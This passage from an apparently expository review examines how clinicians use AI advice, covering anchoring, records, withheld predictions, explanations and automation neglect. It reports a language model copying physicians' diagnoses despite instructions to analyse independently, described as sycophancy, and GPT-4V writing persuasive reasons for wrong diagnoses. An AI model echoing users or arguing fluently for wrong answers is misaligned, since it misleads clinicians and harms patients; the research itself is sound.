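
Clinicians can also influence a language model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians in the AI-second group pasted their answers into the system together with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently anyway. The researchers checked 29 cases from each group to see whether the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had not.

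Everett and colleagues call this anchoring by the AI and relate it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Their check was small, and they decided on it after the trial. But *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports a similar influence, finding that clinicians' input can make a model's advice better or worse.

If the AI's list partly copies the physician's, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. A physician who treats that agreement as independent confirmation counts her own opinion twice, an error called correlation neglect. The AI is also less likely to suggest a diagnosis she has overlooked, and finding such diagnoses is the main reason to ask for a second opinion.

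The software could avoid this problem by asking the clinician to commit to a diagnosis first and sending the model only the facts of the case, not her diagnosis. It could then show her the model's analysis and compare it with her own. An image model like the one in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment already avoids the problem because it receives only the X-ray.

### Advice that stays on the patient's file

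A clinician may also respond differently if other people can later see that she disagreed with the AI. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half the X-rays showed lung cancer, and the radiologists decided for each one whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

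The first session had no AI. In the others, the radiologists saw results from invented AI systems, which were wrong on the same 12 X-rays each time. In one session, the researchers told them that the hospital would keep the AI's results in the patient's file, and in another that it would delete them. In the final session, the hospital would again keep the results, and the AI also drew a box around any suspicious area.

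| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Unneeded follow-ups when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice had a large effect in every condition. Keeping the AI's result on file had a much smaller effect. It raised unneeded follow-ups by 5.5 points (p = 0.03) and missed cancers by 6.3 points, though the second increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists see agreeing with the AI as safer when its findings are kept on record.

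This idea is plausible but has very little evidence behind it. One of the six radiologists saw through the cover story, so the analysis covers only five. With eight false-alarm X-rays each, they made 40 readings per condition, so a difference of 5.5 points is about two readings. The change in missed cancers is about one reading out of 20. Nobody in the experiment faced a lawsuit or an upset patient, though, so a real record might affect radiologists more than this simulated one did.

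More surprisingly, missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04) in the session with boxes, even though the AI had called these X-rays normal and so had not put boxes on them. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes on other X-rays may have saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the X-rays without boxes. Practice may also explain the drop, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time.

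### Withholding advice that is likely to mislead

A hospital could hide only the part of a model's output that does more harm than good. The researchers who ran the knee MRI experiment proposed a method, AI suppression, for finding that part.

1. Clinicians diagnose the same cases with and without the model's output.
2. Researchers compare each clinician's two diagnoses. They record whether the model corrected her, misled her or did neither.
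3. They fit a statistical model that predicts these outcomes from the AI's output, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a torn ligament is. The prediction also takes account of the clinician's specialty and the difficulty of the scan.
4. They find the range of outputs in which the AI is more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct her. In this experiment, it ran from about 0.10 to 0.88.
5. The system then withholds its output whenever the number falls within this range, and clinicians diagnose those cases alone.

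The method uses only the AI's output and what happened in earlier cases, so nobody has to know in advance whether the AI is right. The range can also differ by type of clinician. It was 0.03 to 0.79 for sports medicine experts and 0.13 to 0.89 for other orthopaedic clinicians.

The researchers estimated the effect by simulation. For the 16 of 200 scans with AI outputs in the risky range, they replaced each clinician's AI-assisted diagnosis with the one she had made without AI.

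| Out of 8,000 readings | All output shown | Risky output withheld |
|---|---|---|
| AI misled the clinician | 132 | 77 |
| AI corrected the clinician | 833 | 806 |
| All clinicians' mistakes | 290 | 265 |

Misleading advice falls by 42%, but accuracy rises by only about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the clinicians' remaining mistakes were unrelated to advice in the risky range. The estimate is probably also too favourable, because the researchers chose and tested the range on the same readings.

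A more serious weakness is the assumption that clinicians who know the AI has withheld its output will behave as if there were no AI. All of the estimated benefit comes from 640 readings (40 clinicians each reading 16 scans), in which clinicians made 25 fewer mistakes. If this knowledge made them four percentage points less accurate on those scans, the benefit would disappear.

### Why silence can act as reassurance

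*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tests this assumption with 259 clinicians. They treated patients who were short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or a combination of these. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other group saw "the model defers to you" in place of any wrong prediction, but usually still saw its predictions about the patient's other possible conditions.

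The researchers decided which predictions to withhold by looking at the correct diagnoses, which no hospital could do. To make the system a little more realistic, they also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The results below are for the conditions whose predictions the system would withhold.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
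| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients with the condition left untreated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients without the condition treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing clinicians the wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them restored five of those points. The remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant, so the recovery may have been larger. When the predictions were withheld, unneeded treatment returned almost to its level without AI, but clinicians left just as many patients untreated as when they saw the wrong predictions.

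For patients with pneumonia, clinicians missed the treatment about as often when the AI gave no prediction as when it wrongly predicted that pneumonia was unlikely. Withholding predictions reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the AI found nothing, as they would with software that only marks suspicious spots. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making everyone confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but clinicians could confirm this and still draw the wrong conclusion. Alternatively, the visible predictions may have drawn their attention. If the screen shows that heart failure is likely and gives no figure for pneumonia, a clinician already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and is less likely to think of pneumonia.

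Some results don't fit the idea of reassurance well. If clinicians had read silence as an all-clear, they should also have treated fewer patients who did not have the condition, but they treated 41% of these patients, against 40% without AI. They also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, which we would not expect from people who felt reassured. Perhaps the message made them less certain, so they held back treatment. Case order may also have influenced the results, because the cases without AI always came first and clinicians may have been more tired or hurried when they reached the others.

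Missed treatment increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians. Still, the difference raises the possibility that people can learn what a deferral means.

Clinicians may be reassured when they see no AI result, so a hospital could decide which results to withhold based on which error is worse. Hiding doubtful positive results should reduce unneeded treatment with few drawbacks. Hiding doubtful negative results seems much less useful, because clinicians in this experiment missed as many patients when the result was hidden as when they saw the wrong result.

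### A verdict or information to weigh

An AI system can give a verdict, such as "fracture present", or information that leaves more of the conclusion to the clinician, such as a probability or a list of options. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment includes a small test of what a verdict adds. Their AI gave a confidence for every finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. A finding with 59% confidence is almost as likely to be present as one with 60%, so a jump in diagnoses at 60% would suggest that radiologists were responding to the triangle.

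Among radiologists who saw the AI's advice from the start, the share of findings marked as present jumped from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. But the share also rose, from 25% to 40%, among radiologists who made their diagnoses before seeing any triangles and seldom changed them. Most of that 15-point rise must reflect real differences between the findings, so the triangle probably accounts for about 13 of the 28 points in the first group. That is still a large effect for a symbol that added no information to the number beside it.

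This might suggest that less direct advice would improve decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In records of 6,928 past patients, the AI's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the doctors' actual decisions. This advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, where doctors are most likely to want help.

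The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments for each. Every physician decided one case without AI. For the other cases, a third of the physicians saw a single recommended treatment, a third saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. A panel of five specialists had rated every treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating.

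| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. The experiment therefore gives some support to the view that indirect advice protects clinicians less well than direct advice.

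The AI's advice was associated with better decisions even though it was optimal less than a third of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to what they call advice adaptation, in which physicians choose a treatment close to the recommended one. If the AI recommends a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, for example, a physician might give the fluid but add a vasopressor. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring treatment in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without AI (p = 0.09). These neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than ones further from the recommendation.

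The other formats led to less helpful changes. Physicians shown options to consider chose one of the listed treatments more often, whether the list was good or poor, and some complained that the options contradicted each other. Warnings could discourage physicians from choosing good treatments. When the AI gave poor advice about which options to avoid, physicians chose one of those options in only 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI.

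Sivaraman and colleagues think that a single recommendation prompts physicians to reconsider the case, while a list uses up their attention. The direct evidence is thin. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. The results also come from only six cases and may depend on how close the AI's mistakes in those cases were to the best treatment.

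Adaptation would look like anchoring on most measures, because in both cases the physician moves towards the advice but stops short of it. Adaptation helps when a slightly wrong recommendation is close to a good one, as it can be with a dose of fluid or an estimate of tumour cells. But a clinician who sees a wrong yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a scan shows cancer, can only accept or reject it, so the sepsis results are a poor guide to how to display that kind of advice.

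## Explanations shown with the advice

Many AI systems show clinicians an explanation with the diagnosis, such as a heat map, a confidence score or a paragraph of reasons. Developers hope that these explanations will help clinicians tell right advice from wrong. But an explanation may simply make the advice more convincing, so that clinicians follow it more often whether or not it is right.

We can tell whether an explanation persuades clinicians or helps them check the advice by measuring their accuracy separately when the model is right (*a*) and when it is wrong (*b*). An explanation that only persuades will raise *a* and lower *b*. One that helps clinicians check the advice should raise *b*, because they catch more errors, without lowering *a*. A study that includes only correct advice can't distinguish the two effects.

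### How the explanations work

Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model. They are often made by calculating how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A clinician may catch an error if the map highlights something irrelevant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) gives the example of a ruler or a surgical mark beside a mole. But as Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a heat map shows which parts of the image influenced the model, not how it interpreted them. A model that mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma will probably highlight the mole, just as a correct model would. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with biased models suggested that even a map that highlights something irrelevant may not help clinicians.

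Other systems mark a suspected abnormality with an arrow, box or outline. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested a breast ultrasound system in which one neural network outlines the suspected tumour and another classifies the image as healthy, benign or malignant. A clinician can check the marked area to see whether anything is there. But an accurate outline doesn't show that the tumour is malignant, and marks don't help with an abnormality that the system missed.

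A system can also explain its advice by showing similar past cases. The system in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) converted each skin photograph into numbers that summarised its appearance, then found three training images with similar numbers and the same diagnosis as the model's prediction. All three images support the prediction even when it is wrong. To catch an error, a clinician has to notice that her patient's skin looks different from the examples and think of alternative diagnoses herself.

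Nicolson and colleagues used a model that makes such comparisons to calculate its estimate. It measures how closely parts of a new image resemble parts of its training images, called prototypes, then weights and combines the similarities. On average, four prototypes were enough to show about 80% of the model's reasoning. A clinician has to judge whether the matching parts show the same anatomy and whether the resemblance matters medically. There may also be an error in the remaining 20% of the reasoning, which she can't see.

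A confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. It helps clinicians find errors only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to each of 100 diagnoses and five of them are wrong. The scores are accurate on average, but clinicians can't use them to tell which five diagnoses are wrong.

Written explanations come from a language model, which may not be the model that made the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, each photograph and their own model's diagnosis, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V wrote an argument for the wrong answer. In one case, their model had labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A reader who compares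 this line with the photograph may not notice the mistake unless they already know that harmless moles can be irregular too.

### Arrows that always point to the right place

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reused the chest X-rays from their 2021 experiment to test the effect of marking regions on the image. They recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Every X-ray came with a proposed diagnosis, and half also had an arrow pointing to the abnormality that supported the diagnosis. A radiologist drew the arrows, but the researchers told about half of the participants that the advice came from an AI.

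The internal and emergency physicians were 5.7 points more accurate with arrows (p = 0.042), and the radiologists were 3.4 points more accurate (p = 0.12). The 2.3-point difference between these gains could easily be due to chance, so the data don't establish the usual reading that arrows help non-specialists but not specialists. Radiologists were also right so often that they had little room to improve, and on the hardest X-ray the arrow seemed to help them substantially too.

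All of the advice in this experiment was correct. The researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so a physician who accepted every suggestion without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped physicians see abnormalities they would have overlooked, or made the advice look more authoritative. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine did rate the advice slightly higher when it came with an arrow.

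We also can't tell how an arrow would affect physicians when the advice is wrong. An arrow pointing to a normal patch of lung might reveal the mistake, or it might lead a physician to think she had missed something subtle. Gaube and colleagues chose to study an ideal case and called for research with incorrect advice.

### Written reasons for right and wrong advice

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students in China 15 written scenarios, each with five possible drugs. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned students to see its advice with or without written reasons.

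Showing reasons with the advice raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. We would expect this pattern if the reasons were persuasive. Khanna and colleagues call it the AI transparency paradox and attribute it to language models writing equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers.

One scenario shows why the reasons are hard to check. A man who has had a heart attack has cholesterol above his target and very high triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood. GPT-4o gives a 70% probability to a drug that mainly lowers cholesterol, with the explanation that cholesterol should come first. A student can easily check the blood results because they are in the question. But to judge whether cholesterol should come first, she needs to know how doctors treat such patients, and with that knowledge she would hardly need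 the advice.

The explanations still improved accuracy overall. Weighting the two effects by how often GPT-4o was right and wrong gives a net gain of 3.3 points. If the effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy with any model that was right more than about 44% of the time. The harm therefore matters most where one type of error is especially dangerous, or where a model often fails for a particular group of patients.

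Khanna and colleagues also used how far students moved towards GPT-4o's advice to estimate how accurate they thought it was. Students who saw reasons treated it as 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Both figures exceed its true accuracy of 73%, but the nine-point gap suggests that students could to some extent tell right advice from wrong. The reasons accounted for only about four points of the excess trust, so students probably also trusted the advice too much when it came without reasons.

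The students who knew more and were suitably unsure of their answers fared worst. For them, explanations added only 3.6 points when the advice was right and took away 12.4 when it was wrong. At GPT-4o's accuracy, that would be a net loss of about 0.7 points. This subgroup result is less certain than the main one. The paper often refers to its participants as physicians, but they were students, and they chose treatments rather than making diagnoses.

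### Whether a confidence score protects clinicians

Khanna and colleagues tested whether confidence scores would make clinicians more careful by showing some students a single recommended drug and others GPT-4o's top two choices with a probability for each. When the advice was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in the first format and 6.6 points in the second. The researchers suggest that the probabilities leave students uncertain, and a convincing explanation then persuades them to choose the wrong answer.

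This comparison shows that probabilities did not protect students from a misleading explanation. The two figures measure the effect of adding reasons to each format, so they don't show that probabilities are harmful on their own. Confidence scores may have helped clinicians in the knee MRI experiment, but that experiment had no group that saw the predictions without the scores.

Rezaeian and colleagues had 28 clinicians classify ten breast ultrasound images at each of five stages. The clinicians began without AI, then saw the AI's classification, then a probability for each possible class, then the tumour's location, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location. More explanation did not always improve their trust or diagnoses. Because everyone went through the stages in the same order, practice could have hidden a harmful effect of the later displays, or fatigue a helpful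 one.

### Skin diagnoses by lay people and physicians

Xu and colleagues ran the largest comparison of different explanations, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They gave lay people and primary care physicians separate tasks. Some participants saw only the model's prediction and a confidence score, while others also saw a heat map, similar cases or written reasons.

The 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each showed melanoma. The model was right about ten and wrong about two. Accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. Written reasons produced the largest average gain, 7.7 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction and score alone. They also produced the largest gain when the model was right (13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction and score alone) and the largest loss when it was wrong (21.1 points, compared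 with 14.6).

Lay people also trusted written reasons too much when the reasons were poor. Three dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation. When the prediction was correct but the explanation was rated low-quality, written reasons helped people about 12 points more than heat maps did. If people had been judging the content, we would expect poor reasons to help them less.

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of various skin diseases, with no patient history, and entered up to three diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's output raised this by about 21 percentage points.

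*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction, although the prediction also came with a confidence score. They gained about 26 points in that condition, compared with 18 when given written reasons, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points in favour of the prediction to four points in favour of the written reasons. The result is weak evidence that explanations held physicians back, and it gives no sign that they helped.

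The other main finding, that physicians resisted wrong advice, is based on their accuracy barely changing when the model was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. However, they had very few right answers to lose. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or roughly 380 across the group. If physicians on their own would have diagnosed 11.5% of those cases correctly, wrong advice could have overturned only about 44 right answers, or 11 for each type of explanation. A physician who dropped her own wrong diagnosis for the model's wrong diagnosis would also have followed wrong advice without lowering the group's accuracy.

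Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only when the model was right. This measure has a similar weakness. A physician who ignores the model and is right 11.5% of the time has about a three in four chance of missing every case the model gets wrong.

Among physicians shown written reasons for the AI's advice, the share who deferred to it was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the advice before making their own diagnosis rather than after. Each of the eight experimental groups had about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to roughly four people. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

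Written reasons may have helped physicians judge when they were likely to be right, a benefit that accuracy alone does not measure. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI. Physicians who can judge this well are more likely to refer the right patients to a specialist, although the experiment did not establish this.

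### The same explanation can help one clinician and hinder another

Specialists have sometimes done better with explanations. The melanoma system in the 2023 study, which marks the signs that dermatologists themselves look for, raised their trust in the system and in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). The published abstract reports a gain of 2.8 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that explanations can help specialists, but an average gain doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors or accepted more of its correct advice.

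In a 2025 experiment, Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but here the participants had to judge by eye. Each participant assessed 65 images without AI, then 65 with the model's estimates, and finally 65 with the estimates and the prototype explanations.

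| | Average error (days) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 23.5 |
| Model's estimate | 15.7 |
| Model's estimate with explanation | 14.3 |
| Model alone | 9.4 |

The model's estimates reduced participants' error significantly, but the further 1.4-day reduction with explanations was not significant. From the published change for each participant, we calculate a 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations, from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. The experiment is too small to rule out either a useful benefit or a modest harm. Participants always saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

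Six participants did better with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. Some of this spread is probably ordinary variation between sessions, but participants' comments suggest they also used the explanations very differently. One wrote that seeing where the model was looking improved her trust and understanding. Another was confused because the highlighted boxes sometimes covered the back of the skull and sometimes the front. A third lost interest in the model after seeing its explanations and stopped revealing its estimates, and her average error rose by 4.4 days.

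The last of these reactions is the opposite of over-reliance. The model was much more accurate than the participants, so an explanation that made it look unreasonable could lead them to reject good advice. Across the group, explanations did not significantly change trust in the model or how far participants moved towards its estimates, although participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates.

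### Giving clinicians something to check against

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* tests an explanation designed to help clinicians check the AI's diagnosis. Alongside the diagnosis of a chest X-ray, the clinician sees four other X-rays in which physicians have confirmed the same disease. The system gives no argument for its diagnosis, so the clinician has only these images to compare with the patient's. The name refers to two safeguards: the system has to retrieve suitable images, and the clinician has to recognise the same disease in the patient's X-ray.

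In the experiment, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays. They saw three with no AI advice, three with only the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and a heat map, and three with the diagnosis and the example X-rays. By design, the AI's diagnosis was wrong in a third of the cases.

When the AI was right, physicians were correct 69% of the time with the examples, 65% with the heat map and 64% with only the diagnosis. When it was wrong, they were correct 27% of the time with the examples or only the diagnosis and 25% with the heat map, compared with 24% without AI. The paper gives 70% as the overall accuracy with examples, but this matches the figure for right advice alone. Averaging over right and wrong advice gives about 55%, three points more than with only the diagnosis.

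The method therefore shows no sign of helping physicians catch errors, which was its main purpose. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, because each of these percentages has a standard error of six or seven points. The examples seemed most useful when physicians were unsure of their answers. In those cases, physicians were right about 30% of the time with examples and 15% with only the diagnosis, but these figures come from small subgroups.

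The next table shows how each explanation changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same kind of advice without that explanation.

| Explanation | Participants | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons, drug choice | Medical students | +6.3 | −4.9 |
| Written reasons, moles | Lay people | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Similar cases, moles | Lay people | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| Heat map, moles | Lay people | +0.9 | −0.7 |
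| Example X-rays | Physicians | +5 | 0 |
| Heat map, X-rays | Physicians | +1 | −2 |
| Arrows, X-rays | Internal and emergency physicians | +5.7 | Not tested |

There is fairly good evidence that written reasons persuade people to follow the advice. In two large experiments, they helped when the advice was right and did harm when it was wrong, although neither experiment tested practising clinicians. The effects of heat maps and similar cases are small enough that they could be due to chance. None of the explanations in the table improved people's ability to catch errors.

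In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the dermatology study, Xu suggests that an expert can test an explanation against what she knows, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation itself as evidence for the advice. This is plausible and fits the example of the irregular mole, but Xu's experiment gives it little support because the physicians had so few correct answers for a bad explanation to change.

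Distinguishing explanations that persuade clinicians from those that help them check the advice is useful for design, but it has not yet been proven to reduce over-reliance. Retrieval systems could make checking easier by showing examples of the most likely alternative diagnosis as well as the predicted one. A fair test would need to give clinicians wrong advice on cases they usually get right alone, since only then could researchers see whether an explanation protects or misleads them.

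## Why clinicians reject correct advice

When clinicians reject correct advice, they make mistakes that the AI could have prevented. These mistakes are easy to overlook because, unlike negative consultations, they would have happened without the AI too.

Suppose a clinician working alone is right in 80 of 100 cases and a model is right in 90. The model is right in 16 of the 20 cases she gets wrong, and wrong in six of the 80 she gets right. She accepts three of the 16 corrections and follows three of the six wrong suggestions, so her accuracy stays at 80%. Following the model in every disagreement would have raised it to 90%. Of her 20 remaining mistakes, 13 come from rejecting correct advice, three come from following wrong advice, and four are cases that she and the model both got wrong. A hospital that counted only negative consultations, in which a clinician abandons a correct diagnosis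 for wrong advice, would find three of these mistakes and miss the 13 caused by rejecting correct advice.

Real experiments show a similar imbalance. In Hedman and colleagues' eardrum study, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice in 174 judgements (negative consultations). In 746 others, they started with a wrong answer, saw correct advice and still didn't give the right answer. Missed corrections were more common partly because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong.

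Specialists can also fail to benefit from a strong model. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 227 radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them, but the radiologists' average performance did not improve.

### Distrust, caution and faulty weighing

Algorithm aversion is a general distrust of algorithms. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a tendency to reject an algorithm's predictions after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms human judgement. Much of the research follows a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. According to an early version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, Dietvorst's group reported in 2018 that people were less averse if they could modify the algorithm's recommendation.

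A clinician may also reject advice because she knows something that the model doesn't have as input. For example, pneumonia is a likely explanation for a white area on a chest X-ray if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. An AI that receives only the X-ray can't take the cough into account, so a radiologist who knows the patient's history may have good reason to overrule it. She will sometimes be wrong to do so, and those cases will count as under-reliance even if overruling the AI in such situations makes her more accurate overall.

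A clinician may accept that the model is useful but still combine its advice badly with her own evidence. She might give the advice too little weight, or fail to notice that it is based on the same shadow she has already seen on the image.

To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what the clinician believed without the AI and how much the AI's prediction should have changed her mind. Agarwal and colleagues designed their experiment to measure both.

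### How radiologists weighed the AI's predictions

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals and estimated the probability of each possible condition. They had either the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The AI model, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and had no access to the clinical history. Before starting, every radiologist saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output.

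Most of the radiologists (159) read each patient's X-ray only once. Another 33 read the X-rays of 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read the X-rays of 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The repeat readings let the researchers compare what a radiologist believed about the same patient with and without AI.

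Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference diagnosis. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The researchers measured error as the difference between the radiologist's probability and the reference diagnosis, so a radiologist who gave a 30% probability to an absent condition had an error of 30 points. The average error was 22 points.

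Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not significantly reduce their average error. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%, which supports the view that radiologists can use information the AI lacks. But the history did not significantly change how far their probabilities were from the AI's, so it does not seem to explain why radiologists moved so little towards the AI's predictions.

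The benchmark for a rational radiologist is Bayes' rule. It uses odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = log(own odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

To find the likelihood ratio, we take patients who look the same to the radiologist and ask how many times more often the AI gives this prediction to those with the condition than to those without it. The researchers then allowed for radiologists who weigh the evidence differently:

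log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

A rational radiologist would give full weight to both the AI's prediction (*b* = 1) and their own evidence (*d* = 1). In the best-fitting version of the model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87, so the radiologists gave their own evidence nearly full weight but gave the AI's prediction only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by four multiplied them by only about 1.4. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect".

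In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also treated it as independent of what they had seen on the same X-ray, an error called correlation neglect. Underweighting alone can't explain why the predictions sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who makes only that mistake moves in the right direction but not far enough, so she still does at least as well as she would without AI.

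### Why uncertain predictions did harm

Radiologists performed better with the AI than without it when it gave a condition a very low probability, but worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The same habits can produce both results, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 50%. The AI then gives a probability of 30%. The AI usually gives higher probabilities to patients with a shadow like this one, so 30% is mild evidence against the condition. If the AI gives this prediction to 20% of such patients who have the condition and 30% of those who don't, her estimate should fall to 40%. A radiologist who ignores the fact that the AI's prediction also reflects the shadow would compare 30% with the 10% average and raise her estimate instead.

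A 2% probability from the AI is evidence against the condition whether or not she allows for the overlap. The table assumes that, among patients with the shadow, the AI gives this prediction to 1% of those who have the condition and 9% of those who don't.

| AI's prediction | Radiologist's first estimate | Rational final estimate | Final estimate with the measured weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 10% | 39% |
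| 30% | 50% | 40% | 59% |

The hypothetical radiologist adjusts her estimate too little after the confident prediction and in the wrong direction after the uncertain one. The real radiologists behaved in much the same way. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas under the rational model they would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the repeat readings by what would happen if a radiologist ignored the overlap.

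| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the right direction, but no further than she should | 24.7% | −11.1 |
| Moves in the right direction, but possibly too far | 53.8% | +3.3 |
| Moves in the wrong direction | 21.5% | +4.3 |

The AI helped a lot in about a quarter of readings and did a little harm in the rest. Weighted by their share of the readings, these changes add up to almost exactly zero, which is how a strong model can have no effect on average.

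The AI also seemed to help radiologists who were unsure without it and to harm those who had confidently ruled a condition out. This pattern is less convincing because ordinary variation between two readings could also produce it. Grouping cases by the AI's confidence avoids this problem.

The explanation based on overlapping evidence fits the data well, but the researchers did not preregister that part of the analysis. The reference diagnosis also came from expert opinion rather than a definitive test, though the main results held when the researchers used only cases with a clear expert verdict.

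Open distrust is a poor explanation for the low weight radiologists gave the AI's advice. In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% considered the AI inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. They may have been reluctant to change their judgments much on anyone's advice, as people often are. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't distinguish this reluctance from algorithm aversion.

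### Choosing between a trial and a model

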